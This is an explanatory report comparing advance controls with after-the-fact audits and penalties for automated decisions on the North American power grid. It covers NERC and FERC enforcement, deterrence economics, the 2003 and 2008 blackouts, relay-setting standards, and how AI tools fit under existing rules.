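# Audit and enforcement after the fact versus control in advance for automated decisions in critical infrastructure

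## Control in advance and review afterwards: the terms and the timescales

Electricity grids, financial markets and aircraft depend on machines that act without waiting for a person. A protective relay, one of the simplest, disconnects a line or machine when its measurements look like a fault. When a tree branch touches a high-voltage line, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open, which usually cuts power to the line in less than a tenth of a second. Nobody in the control room approves this, because it is over before the alarm appears on a screen. If the relay acts wrongly and helps to black out a city, engineers may need months to establish why, and a regulator may fine the owner years after the power comes back.

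Can audits, investigations and penalties govern decisions that no human can stop in time, and what does control in advance add? These questions predate AI, but AI has made them more pressing. In *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out that operators have historically secured this infrastructure on the assumption that people make the decisions at a human pace. Advanced AI systems bring machine-speed decisions into settings that were not designed for them.

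### The two approaches

Ex-ante control is any limit, approval or check that applies before an automated decision takes effect. Its main forms are:

- approval, where a regulator or grid operator must accept a device, a setting or a company before it goes into service;
- technical standards, which lay down how equipment must behave, for instance how long a generator must stay connected during a brief dip in voltage;
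- built-in limits, which a device cannot exceed whatever its controller calculates;
- runtime checks, which automatically test each proposed action in the moment before it executes, and which matter most for AI controllers and agents;
- human sign-off, where a person must agree before the action goes ahead.

Human sign-off needs a person at the moment of action, so it cannot be used for actions that must happen within milliseconds. The other forms of control in advance can work at that speed because people do their part beforehand.

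Ex-post review is any checking or enforcement that happens after a decision has taken effect. It includes audits of a company's records and equipment, investigations of particular events, penalties, lawsuits to make a firm pay for harm (liability), and incident reports on what went wrong.

The North American grid uses both control in advance and review afterwards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees it. According to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide, no NERC standard takes effect in the United States until FERC approves it. A company that wants to serve as a balancing authority, the body that matches generation to demand in its area, must first show that it has the tools, training and procedures to do the job. Once it is running, it faces scheduled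 audits, random spot checks, investigations and possibly penalties.

In practice the two approaches overlap. A rule written in advance has little force unless somebody later checks for breaches, and an audit done after a relay is installed can still catch a bad setting in time to correct it before the next fault. Shavell (2012), an economist at Harvard Law School, distinguished regulation from negligence law by when compliance is checked. Authorities ordinarily check compliance with regulation whether or not harm has occurred, while courts examine a firm's care under a negligence rule only after harm. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post in competition law enforcement* (Bougette, Budzinski and Marty, 2025) describes the boundary in competition law as blurred and proposes a hybrid of the two approaches.

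### How fast the machines are, and how slow the review

Engineers often describe grid events in cycles of alternating current. In North America one cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second.

| What happens | How long it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A relay and breaker disconnect a faulted high-voltage line | Typically 3 to 5 cycles, or 0.05 to 0.08 seconds | Common engineering figure; length of a cycle from FERC |
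| Generators automatically adjust after a sudden loss of supply | A fraction of a second, before operators can act | FERC |
| Operators bring the system back within normal limits after losing a line or generator | As soon as practical, and within 30 minutes | FERC |
| The owner of a breaker that operated completes a required step in reviewing the operation | Within 120 calendar days | *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, a NERC standard |
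| NERC audits the regional bodies that enforce its standards | Every five years | FERC's *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021) |
| A penalty becomes final | On the 31st day after NERC files it, if nobody appeals and FERC does not review it | FERC |

One step in the owner's review can take up to 120 days, or about ten million seconds, which is more than a hundred million times as long as the event under review. The wait for a penalty is longer than the 31 days in the last row, which begin only when NERC files its notice. Before that, somebody has to find the breach and establish the facts, and in the vast majority of cases the company and the enforcers then negotiate a settlement. The five-year interval applies to NERC's supervision of its regional enforcers, and audits of the power companies follow a separate schedule.

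Control in advance can also be slow, but the delay does less harm. NERC and its regional bodies have nine months to certify a new balancing authority or transmission operator. The grid can usually tolerate that wait because the company does not begin its new role until it is certified.

### What a penalty can reach

A fine cannot undo a transmission line trip, but the trip usually follows from a choice that people made much earlier. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2012) describes relays that continuously measure voltage and current on a transmission line and operate when the impedance, roughly the ratio of voltage to current, falls within their settings. A short circuit raises the current and lowers the voltage, so the ratio drops, and the relay trips the line when the ratio falls below a value that an engineer chose. If that value is too low, the relay will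 miss some real faults, and if it is too high, the relay may disconnect a healthy line that is only carrying a heavy load.

A setting is a number or rule that people choose in advance and that determines when a device acts by itself. Devices other than relays also have settings. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) describes control systems, the equipment that automatically adjusts things like voltage and line loading, as working within pre-defined limits.

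After-the-fact enforcement can still be useful for machine-speed decisions because the people who choose a relay's settings can respond to a fine, and so can any other owner who hears about it. For example, operators of Australian wind farms paid penalties over settings they had used without approval before South Australia's 2016 blackout.

The argument gets weaker as the link between the choice and the action becomes less direct. An investigator can compare a relay's setting with the standard and see whether someone set it wrongly, but a trained AI model's behaviour may not correspond to any number that someone chose. People still decide whether to install the model, what it may control and what happens when it fails, and penalties can influence those decisions. Thapa and colleagues call it "bounded deployment" when an operator deliberately restricts an AI system's authority, its connections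 and the damage it could do.

### The deterrence calculation

Deterrence is the effect of an expected penalty on the choices people make before any breach. In the standard economic account, a firm compares the cost of taking care with the probability of a penalty times its size. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, wrote this down for accidents and lawsuits. The firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

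x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more on care, x. The probability that the firm faces a suit after an accident is q, the harm is h, and the firm's assets are y. A firm that is held liable pays min(h, y), the smaller of the two, because it cannot pay more than it has. The cost to society is x + p(x) × h. The two expressions match only when a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm spends too little on care.

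An example with invented round numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that a company could pay $2 million for an independent check of its relay settings. Without the check, there is a 5% chance over the life of the settings that a wrong one causes a blackout costing the public $200 million. With the check, the chance is 1%. The check therefore avoids an expected $8 million of harm (4% of $200 million) for $2 million, and is plainly worth doing. Now suppose that a blackout leads to a penalty only half the time. What the company does depends on the penalty:

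| Penalty (invented figures) | Expected penalty that the check avoids | Does the $2 million check pay for the company? |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million, equal to the harm | 4% × 50% × $200 million = $4 million | Yes |
| Capped by law at $20 million | 4% × 50% × $20 million = $0.4 million | No |
| $100 million, paid at once | 4% × 50% × $100 million = $2 million | Break-even |
| $100 million, paid five years later, at 8% interest | About $1.4 million | No |

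With the cap, a company that counts only its own costs skips the check. Making the penalty certain would not change this, since 4% of $20 million is only $0.8 million. The cap has the same effect here as limited assets do in Shavell's formula.

The last row of the example shows the effect of delay alone. A five-year delay reduces the value of the penalty by about a third, which is enough to change a close decision but small compared with the effect of the cap. A low cap or a poor chance of detection can therefore weaken deterrence more than slow enforcement does. The example assumes that the company knows the odds and that its managers care about a penalty five years away, but managers who expect to have left by then may not care.

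### When liability is enough, and when it is not

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that help in choosing between control in advance and review afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape suit, and administrative cost. The paper discusses accidents in general, and this report extends its argument to infrastructure.

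Liability often makes better use of what firms know than control in advance does. The owner of a plant usually understands its equipment better than a regulator does, and a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, which in Shavell's 1983 model is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. But on a power grid, an owner may know its own inverters thoroughly and have little idea what will happen if hundreds of others trip in the same second. Inverters are the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. The grid operator is better placed to know how the grid will respond if many of them trip at once.

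Because harms from AI are hard to foresee, some writers put more weight on measures taken after the fact. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that controls in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once a system is in use, and that scholars have neglected mechanisms for responding after harm. This is a fair point, but limited foresight also weakens liability, whose informational advantage comes from the firm knowing its own risks. If the developer cannot foresee the harm either, the threat of a lawsuit gives it little guidance about what to fix.

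Firms' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause is a reason to favour regulation. Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, notes that the problem affects large firms as well as individuals, and that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of it. A regional blackout could plausibly cost more than the company whose relay started it is worth.

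The chance of escaping suit also favours control in advance. Shavell expected some of those responsible to escape because harm may be hard to trace to its source or may be spread thinly over many people. Both are true of a cascade, a chain of automatic disconnections in which each one helps to cause the next. Dozens of devices contribute, and millions of customers each lose a few hours of power, so few of them have reason to sue.

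Administrative cost, by contrast, favours review afterwards. Regulators have to inspect firms whether or not anything has gone wrong, while courts spend time only on the cases where something has. Shavell (2012) showed that this makes the negligence rule cheaper to administer, and that it makes sense to examine a firm's behaviour in more detail after harm than under routine regulation. A blackout investigation, for example, is more detailed than a compliance checklist.

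Liability may be adequate for a small failure with one obvious culprit. When a failure is large and several parties share responsibility, it becomes doubtful both that they can pay for the damage and that the harm can be traced to them, so the case for control in advance is much stronger. Shavell reached a similar view about serious hazards to health and the environment, which he thought the law should constrain directly.

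### Using both

Firms often face both regulation in advance and liability afterwards. US drug makers, for example, must test a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration licenses it, and remain liable if it later injures people. Economists had mostly treated the two approaches as substitutes and preferred the cheaper one. Shavell's 1983 model gave one reason to combine them: regulation sets a minimum for everyone, and liability pushes the more dangerous firms above it. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would need without liability. If firms have too few assets, or are too likely to escape suit, liability adds nothing and safety depends on regulation alone.

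Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. The firms in their model have enough money and do not escape suit, but they cannot be sure how much care a court will demand. The 1987 working paper by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen gives the reasoning. Extra care makes accidents less costly on average and lowers the chance that a court finds the firm negligent. When the legal standard is fairly clear, a little more care lowers that chance a lot, and firms tend to take too much. When the standard is very uncertain, more care lowers it only slightly, and firms take too little. The working paper gives genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of high uncertainty.

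In this model, a safety standard set in advance always raises the level of care, so it helps where firms would otherwise take too little care and does harm where they already take too much. Where it helps, the regulator should generally set it below the ideal level of care, because liability will lead firms to make up the difference. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a comment on the article, later added a premise that completed the argument. Another article, *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, finds a case for using liability and regulation together where victims can receive only partial compensation, as with death or serious injury. Similarly, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend controls on AI hardware only for risks that justify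 acting in advance.

These models do not include time, so they cannot show what happens when one bad setting trips a hundred machines before anyone has learned from the first. They also assume that firms always meet the regulatory standard. On a real grid, an owner can install a setting that breaks the rules, and the mistake may stay hidden until an audit or a fault reveals it.

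## How the North American grid is audited and penalised

Until 2007, American power companies followed reliability standards voluntarily. After the blackout of August 2003, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which told FERC to certify one organisation to write and enforce mandatory standards. FERC chose NERC in orders issued in 2006, and the first 83 standards took effect in June 2007. In its 2026 notices, FERC still cites those orders, and the appeals court decision that upheld them, as the basis of the system.

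The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cyber and physical security, while the operations and planning standards cover matters such as relay maintenance, equipment ratings and what operators must do when a line fails. Six regional bodies, including WECC in the West, SERC in the south-east and Texas RE, do most of the daily enforcement under NERC's supervision.

### Who has to comply

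A company has to follow the standards only once NERC has placed it on a compliance registry, which lists companies by roles such as owning generators, operating transmission lines, and balancing supply and demand. Many companies have several roles. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) counted 480 registered companies in the US part of its region in February 2026, of which 365 owned generators.

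Registration determines who can be penalised. For years the registry left out many mid-sized solar, wind and battery plants, although their inverters can trip within a fraction of a second of a disturbance. NERC has been adding them under a FERC-approved plan, which covers inverter-based plants with a total capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts) that connect at 60 kilovolts or more. According to NERC's report *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025), the registrations were to take effect on 15 May 2026. WECC alone expected about 150 new owners.

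### How breaches come to light

The regional bodies have several ways of finding out whether a company complies:

- Compliance audits are scheduled reviews of a company's records, procedures and equipment. NERC's rules require one at least every three years for reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators, the companies with the most direct control over the grid. Other companies wait longer, traditionally about six years, on a schedule that depends on the risk they pose.
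- Spot checks cover a few requirements and can happen between audits.
- In a self-certification, the company reviews its own compliance with certain requirements and attests to the result.
- In a self-report, the company tells its regional body about a breach it has found.
- Investigations usually follow a blackout, a near miss or a complaint. FERC can open its own.

Audits rarely come as a surprise. The regional body sends a notice of intent 270 days ahead and a formal audit letter 90 days ahead. Nine months is enough time for a company to correct wrong settings and tidy up its paperwork before the auditors arrive.

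An audit covers only selected requirements. Staff first assess the company's particular risks and plan how to oversee it. NERC and the regional bodies also publish national priorities each year, most recently in the *2026 CMEP IP*, which Texas RE distributes. Auditors check samples within the chosen requirements. For relays, they might ask for the settings of a few dozen devices, the calculations behind them and the dates of the last tests.

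Because auditors check only a sample, they are good at finding repeated mistakes but poor at finding isolated ones, even though a single wrong relay setting can trip a healthy line on a hot afternoon. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 relays and an auditor checks 30 at random. If 50 relays have wrong settings, the auditor has about a 79% chance of finding at least one. If only one relay is wrong, the chance is 3%.

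FERC also runs its own cybersecurity audits. *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*, by the security company Industrial Defender, describes FERC staff requesting data, visiting sites, interviewing employees at several levels, reviewing documents and watching how staff operate the equipment. The auditors see how a system is configured and how people manage it, but they do not review the decisions it makes from second to second. A separate NERC standard, described in the next section, requires owners to review individual relay operations.

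FERC staff published *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) in October. According to *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025), in the law firm bulletin Troutman Energy Report, most of the audited companies' protection processes met the standards, but some possible breaches and security risks remained. One lesson in the staff report was that companies should include small generators and batteries spread across the network when rating how much damage the loss of a control centre could do, because that rating determines how strict the security rules are.

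### From breach to penalty

Suppose a company discovers it has missed the testing deadline for a dozen relays and reports this to its regional body. The staff there grade the breach. NERC assigned each requirement a risk factor (lower, medium or high) when it wrote the standard. The staff add a severity level based on how far the company fell short, for example the share of its relays that were overdue. They then judge whether this particular breach posed a minimal, moderate or serious danger to the grid.

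The company must also fix the breach, which NERC calls mitigation. According to training slides in Texas RE's *Reliability 201 Self Reporting*, a mitigation needs the date the breach ended and at least one step to prevent a recurrence. Testing the twelve relays would supply the date, and an automatic reminder before each deadline might be the preventive step.

What happens next depends mainly on the risk:

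| Outcome | Typical use | Financial penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal risk | None |
| Find, fix, track and report | Minimal or moderate risk | None |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | Moderate risk, in a short standard form | Usually modest, sometimes zero |
| Full notice of penalty | Serious risk, or a large group of breaches | Can reach millions of dollars |

FERC approved the two lightest outcomes in 2012 and 2015 so that staff could spend less time on minor cases. Light treatment could hide serious breaches, so FERC and NERC staff jointly check a sample each year. *NERC Annual Compliance Report Highlights* (McMillan, 2025) reports that one review covered 32 of 173 "find, fix, track and report" cases. *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (RTO Insider, 2025) reported in December that the latest review had found no issues.

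When the regional body does seek a penalty, NERC's Sanction Guidelines direct it to consider the company's compliance history, whether the company reported the breach itself and cooperated, and whether managers took part in an intentional breach or tried to conceal one. In one decision, SERC raised a penalty because the changes the company had made after an earlier breach failed to catch the new one, but it gave the company credit for cooperating. NERC then files the penalty with FERC, which can review it before it becomes final.

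Federal regulations currently allow penalties of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day (eCFR, *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*). FERC raised the maximum from $1,544,521 in January 2025, and it applies the maximum in force on the day it assesses a penalty, even if the breach happened years earlier. The White House budget office cancelled the usual increase for 2026 because the government shutdown had left it without the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

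In theory, a 100-day breach could cost a company $158 million, but actual penalties are usually far smaller. RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* (2026) reported in March 2026 that Georgia Power had agreed to pay $175,000 in a settlement, about a ninth of the maximum daily penalty for one violation.

Enforcers can also choose not to penalise a breach. NERC's new standard PRC-029-1 requires solar, wind and battery plants to stay connected during (or "ride through") brief voltage and frequency disturbances. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026), NERC issued guidance that year on enforcement discretion for breaches of the standard's design requirements, because of constraints across the industry. The reason may well be sound, since an owner cannot install equipment that manufacturers have not yet supplied. But a plant that cannot ride through a disturbance will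 still disconnect during one, even if its owner is not penalised.

### The latest figures

In the first half of 2025, NERC and the regional bodies received 863 reports of possible breaches, nearly 80% of which companies had found through their own checks. Fewer than 10% of the cases that the enforcers processed in that period involved moderate or serious risk. Some of those cases ended with "find, fix, track and report", which carries no penalty, so probably fewer than one case in ten led to a fine.

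Companies fix violations much faster than enforcers close the cases. Over the previous five years, companies finished about 80% of their completed mitigations within six months of the report. During the first half of 2025, the enforcers cut their stock of cases from 2024 and earlier by nearly 18%, so more than four-fifths of those cases were still open after at least six months. They worked faster in the second half, and the overall backlog fell by nearly 50% over the year, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026).

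Cybersecurity (CIP) standards account for most reported breaches. Five of them accounted for more than 800 breaches in 2025, compared with 89 for PRC-005, the most frequently reported operations standard, which covers the maintenance of protection systems. NERC explains that some CIP standards cover things companies do constantly, such as installing software patches and changing who has access, so there are more chances to make mistakes.

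The smaller group, the operations standards, matters more for machine-speed decisions. In the first half of 2025 the three most reported of these were PRC-005, FAC-008 on facility ratings and MOD-025 on generator capability. A facility rating is the maximum current that a line or transformer can safely carry, and engineers use it to set relays. If the rating is wrong, a relay may work exactly as set and still trip a healthy line.

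It is hard to tell from these numbers whether enforcement makes the grid safer. In the West, companies reported 50% more CIP breaches than four years earlier, according to the May edition of WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). That could mean worse security or better detection. NERC reasonably treats a high volume of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at finding their own mistakes, but this means that neither a rise nor a fall in the total proves much.

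Repeat offending is a better measure. Over five years, fewer than 16% of the moderate and serious cases that NERC filed involved an earlier breach similar enough to make the outcome harsher. This suggests that most companies do not make the same serious mistake twice, though it may also reflect how rarely anyone checks. To get better evidence, FERC ordered NERC in December 2024 to propose measures of how well its standards and enforcement programme work, which NERC submitted in *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025).

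### The Florida blackout of 2008

On 26 February 2008 a field engineer for Florida Power & Light (FPL) was investigating a failed switch at a Miami substation. FPL later said that the engineer had disabled two levels of relay protection, which the company's procedures did not allow. Relays would normally have cleared the short circuit that followed within about a tenth of a second, but with both levels disabled it lasted about 1.7 seconds, until more distant equipment disconnected it.

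The delay lowered the voltage over a wide area. Two nuclear reactors at Turkey Point shut down automatically, along with other generators, and the grid's frequency fell. Relays around the state then cut off customers to bring demand back in line with supply. The grid lost 22 transmission lines, about 4,300 megawatts of generation and about 3,650 megawatts of customer demand. No operator could have intervened in time. Most of the automatic equipment worked properly, and the damage might have been much worse without it.

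FERC and NERC investigated the blackout together. On 8 October 2009, a little over 19 months after it happened, FERC approved a $25 million settlement in which FPL agreed to pay $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and to spend $5 million on improving reliability. In March 2010 the Florida Reliability Coordinating Council, which oversaw the state's grid, settled for $350,000.

The settlement was large by the standards of NERC enforcement but small next to the harm. If each undelivered megawatt-hour was worth $10,000 to customers, a round figure within the range that planners use, a loss of 3,650 megawatts cost the public $36.5 million an hour. The settlement was therefore equal to the cost of about 40 minutes of the blackout at its worst.

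The failure began with a person's choice, which a penalty can influence, but the penalty could not make up for the missing check on the day. FPL's procedures forbade what the engineer did, yet nothing physically prevented it. If FPL had required a second person to approve any work that disabled both levels of protection, that person could have objected before the short circuit.

### A $10 million cybersecurity penalty

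In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty against a company it did not name, for 127 breaches of the CIP standards. The penalty came to about $79,000 per breach and was the largest NERC had proposed for cybersecurity at the time. NERC rated 13 of the breaches as serious, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal, and decided that together they posed a serious risk.

Audits and self-reports had revealed the 127 breaches, which had built up over several years. They concerned matters such as access to sensitive systems, the tracking of equipment changes and the keeping of required records. NERC could act on a breach even if it had not caused a blackout. It blamed weak oversight by managers and poor communication between parts of the company.

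Other companies learned less from the case than they might have. NERC withheld the company's name to avoid helping attackers, and since 2020 FERC and NERC have kept entire cybersecurity penalty filings confidential. This protects the companies but weakens deterrence. FERC's anonymised reports on lessons from its audits make up for some of that, and its staff published a new edition in 2026.

### AI tools under the same rules

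Most of the standards were in place before utilities began to use modern AI. In a 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations, NERC treated these tools as support for the trained operators in the control room, who remain responsible for running the grid.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, described two machine-learning tools it was using. One forecasts how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, and the other detects unusual price movements. For real-time operations, ERCOT envisaged tools that make recommendations to its operators. It also warned that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles.

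Keeping operators responsible makes sense when they have several minutes to consider a recommendation. It becomes less meaningful as that time gets shorter, and an operator who almost always accepts the tool's advice provides little check.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) treat it as unsettled whether a breach caused by an AI system would bring the same penalty as one caused by a person. They note that companies face substantial penalties for unintentional breaches as well as intentional ones. The standards apply to the registered company, not to whoever or whatever made the decision, which suggests that the company would be liable either way. A transmission operator that fails to bring a line back within its limits in time has breached the standard even if the mistake began with a faulty forecast.

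The size of the penalty is harder to predict. The factors in the Sanction Guidelines concern how people behave, such as whether managers knew of a breach and whether the company had a working compliance programme. With an AI system, the argument would probably be about how the company had tested the model and what it had allowed the model to control. NERC can penalise only registered companies, which would normally exclude the firm that built the model. A utility might sue its supplier, but the same lawyers point out that courts may struggle to decide who is at fault when a model makes a bad prediction, and that ordinary insurance policies may exclude losses from AI.

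Frequent updates are a more immediate difficulty. The CIP-010 standard requires companies to keep a baseline record of important computer systems, including details such as the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Staff must authorise and document any change from the baseline. This is a control in advance, and it suits equipment that changes a few times a year.

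A supplier may update an AI model on its own servers without changing anything in the baseline. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), a post from a security consultancy, Keirsten Brager gives the example of a model update that alters the recommendation an operator sees, which the utility's approval process may miss. A supplier might also switch on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier. Brager suggests that utilities first list every AI tool they use and what it connects to, then decide which changes to models, prompts, data sources and permissions need testing and approval. An auditor could check such a list, but little of this falls clearly within the present standard, and Brager accepts that some AI tools will remain outside the CIP rules while still posing operational risks.

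As of August 2026, none of the state commissions that oversee local utilities and their prices had issued formal guidance on utilities' use of AI in their operations, according to Mondaq. Only the Arizona Corporation Commission had opened a formal inquiry. It asked electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, buying supplies and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October 2026. Those uses are slower than controlling equipment, so the inquiry may produce little information about decisions that take effect in seconds.

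The industry is also developing ways to assess AI systems before deployment. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded research organisation, has launched the SAFERai.power project. According to the trade magazine T&D World, the project will produce a framework setting out how AI systems might fail, how much autonomy they have and what guardrails they need. It will also provide an open-source toolkit for assessing particular uses, and templates for suppliers and utilities to document the risks. The more than 25 founding members include NERC, several grid operators, Microsoft and Nvidia.

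The templates could be the most useful part for enforcement. An auditor who wants to know why a utility trusted an AI tool may now find no record of the decision, but a completed template would show what the utility knew when it approved the tool. EPRI cannot make anyone fill in the templates, and NERC could do so only by writing the assessment into a standard.

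## Protective relays: automatic decisions reviewed one by one

Company audits sample a few relay settings every few years, but relays operate every day. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* counted 1,223 operations of protection systems (relays and the equipment that works with them) in the western region in the last three months of 2025, or about 13 a day. NERC's standards require owners to examine these operations and identify the ones that went wrong. Other standards limit in advance how engineers may set the relays, and the most important of those limits were a response to the August 2003 blackout.

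### How a distance relay decides

The most common relay on transmission lines, the distance or impedance relay, is the kind that trips when the ratio of voltage to current falls too low. That ratio is the apparent impedance Z, in ohms:

Z = V / I

Here V is the voltage and I the current at the relay's end of the line. During a short circuit, Z is roughly the impedance of the wire between the relay and the fault, so it indicates how far away the fault is. A 345-kilovolt (kV) line has an impedance of about 0.6 ohms per mile, so a fault 50 miles away gives roughly 30 ohms. The relay trips the line if Z stays within a set limit, called the relay's reach, for longer than a set delay.

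The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that each relay has three such zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, and trips after a slight delay. Zone 3 extends well past the far end and trips after one to two seconds, as a backup in case the equipment on the next line fails to clear a fault there.

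Zone 3's long reach can make a heavily loaded line look like a distant fault. Heavy load raises the current, and if the grid is under strain the voltage also falls. Both changes lower Z, the impedance the relay measures.

The relay also uses how far the current lags the voltage. In a short circuit the lag is large, often 80 degrees or more, while ordinary load current is nearly in step with the voltage. A distance relay therefore reaches furthest at the angle typical of faults. But if a line carries a lot of reactive power, which supports voltage but does no useful work, the lag grows and the load looks more like a fault.

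### The blackout of 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, began having computer failures at 14:14 that afternoon. Starting at 15:05, three of its 345 kV lines failed after touching trees that the company had not trimmed. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:05 | The first of the three 345 kV lines fails |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips on its zone 3 relay |
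| 16:08:59 and 16:09:06 | Two more 345 kV lines in Ohio trip |
| 16:10:36 to 16:10:39 | Lines across Michigan trip, and northern Ohio loses its last 345 kV link to Pennsylvania |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have disconnected |

The Sammis–Star line had no fault when it tripped. Its current was above the emergency rating, its voltage was low, and it was carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day. The relay calculated a low impedance and tripped the line, as designed. This cut the 345 kV path from the south-east into northern Ohio.

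In the next five minutes, thirteen more important lines tripped in the same way. Some were tripped by zone 2 relays in Michigan, which engineers had set to reach more than twice as far as necessary and to act with no deliberate delay. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in the United States and Canada. Some areas had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

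The investigators concluded that the relays greatly accelerated the blackout's spread but did not cause it. Without those trips, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something. One Ohio line, Dale–West Canton, lasted 20 minutes at 160–180% of its normal rating. The investigators thought the system might have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour, which could have given operators time to disconnect some customers in Ohio and save the rest. Nobody can be sure they would have done so, since FirstEnergy had already had an hour of line failures.

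All these relays operated according to their settings, so an engineer looking for a broken device would have found none. Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kV and above because heavy load could trip them. But the reliability standards were still voluntary, so nobody could require the other regions to do the same.

### PRC-023: a limit on settings

In early 2004 NERC told owners to check the zone 3 relays on their high-voltage lines. The check later became mandatory under standard PRC-023, which FERC approved in March 2010, more than six years after the blackout. The standard covers lines of 200 kV and above, and lower-voltage lines that planners identify as critical.

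Owners can choose among several criteria. Under the first, a relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, using the rating for a period as close as possible to four hours. Engineers check this with the voltage at 85% of normal and the current lagging by 30 degrees. For a distance relay, the reach at that angle must therefore be less than

Z = (0.85 × V) / (√3 × 1.5 × I)

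Here V is the voltage between two of the line's three conductors, I is the rated current, and dividing by √3 gives the voltage between one conductor and earth. Take a 345 kV line with an illustrative rating of 2,000 amperes:

Z = (0.85 × 345,000) / (1.732 × 1.5 × 2,000) = 293,250 / 5,196 ≈ 56 ohms

The table compares a relay just inside this limit with one that reaches 75 ohms. All the load cases assume a 30-degree lag, and the figures are invented.

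| Condition on the line | Z | Relay reaching 75 ohms | Relay just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rated current, normal voltage | 100 ohms | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| 30% overload, voltage at 90% | 69 ohms | Trips | Stays closed |
| 50% overload, voltage at 85% | 56 ohms | Trips | On the verge of tripping |
| Short circuit: 10,000 amperes, voltage at 40% | 8 ohms | Trips | Trips |

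The relay that reaches 75 ohms would work correctly for years. Its owner would discover the problem only when the relay disconnected a healthy line while the grid was already in trouble, when losing the line would do the most harm.

The limit leaves a margin, but a large overload can still use it up. One of the Ohio lines in 2003 tripped with its voltage at 80% of normal, below the 85% the standard assumes. At that voltage, a relay set exactly at the limit would trip at 141% of the rated current instead of 150%. Heavy reactive power reduces the margin more because it increases the angle between voltage and current. A common type of relay has a circular zone that reaches furthest at about 85 degrees. If such a relay just meets the limit at 30 degrees, it reaches further at 45 degrees, and at 85% voltage it would trip at only 112% of the rated current.

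A shorter reach also makes the relay a weaker backup for faults on neighbouring lines. Modern digital relays ease this conflict because engineers can set them to exclude the region where load normally falls and keep a long reach at the angles typical of faults.

PRC-023 is easy to audit, because an auditor needs only the line's rating, the relay's settings and a calculator.

### PRC-004: a review of each operation

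When a protection system opens a circuit breaker, NERC's *PRC-004-6* requires the breaker's owner to identify within 120 days whether its own equipment misoperated. A misoperation is a protection system acting when it should not, or failing to act when it should. The standard divides misoperations into six categories: failure to trip, slow trip and unnecessary trip, each either during a fault or at another time.

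In one of the standard's examples, a fault occurs on one line and its relays clear it properly. A relay on a different line should have received a signal blocking it from tripping, but somebody had left the transmitter's switch off, so the second line also trips, which counts as an unnecessary trip during a fault. The review would lead the owner to the switch, and probably to the procedure that allowed someone to leave it off.

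Once the owner has found a cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective action plan and assess whether the correction applies to its other protection systems, including those at other sites. Alternatively, it can declare that a correction is beyond its control or would not improve reliability. If several companies own parts of the protection system, the breaker's owner must notify the others within the 120 days, and each of them has at least 60 days to review its own part. A shared case can take 180 days to identify and a total of 240 days to reach a plan, even if everybody finds the cause promptly.

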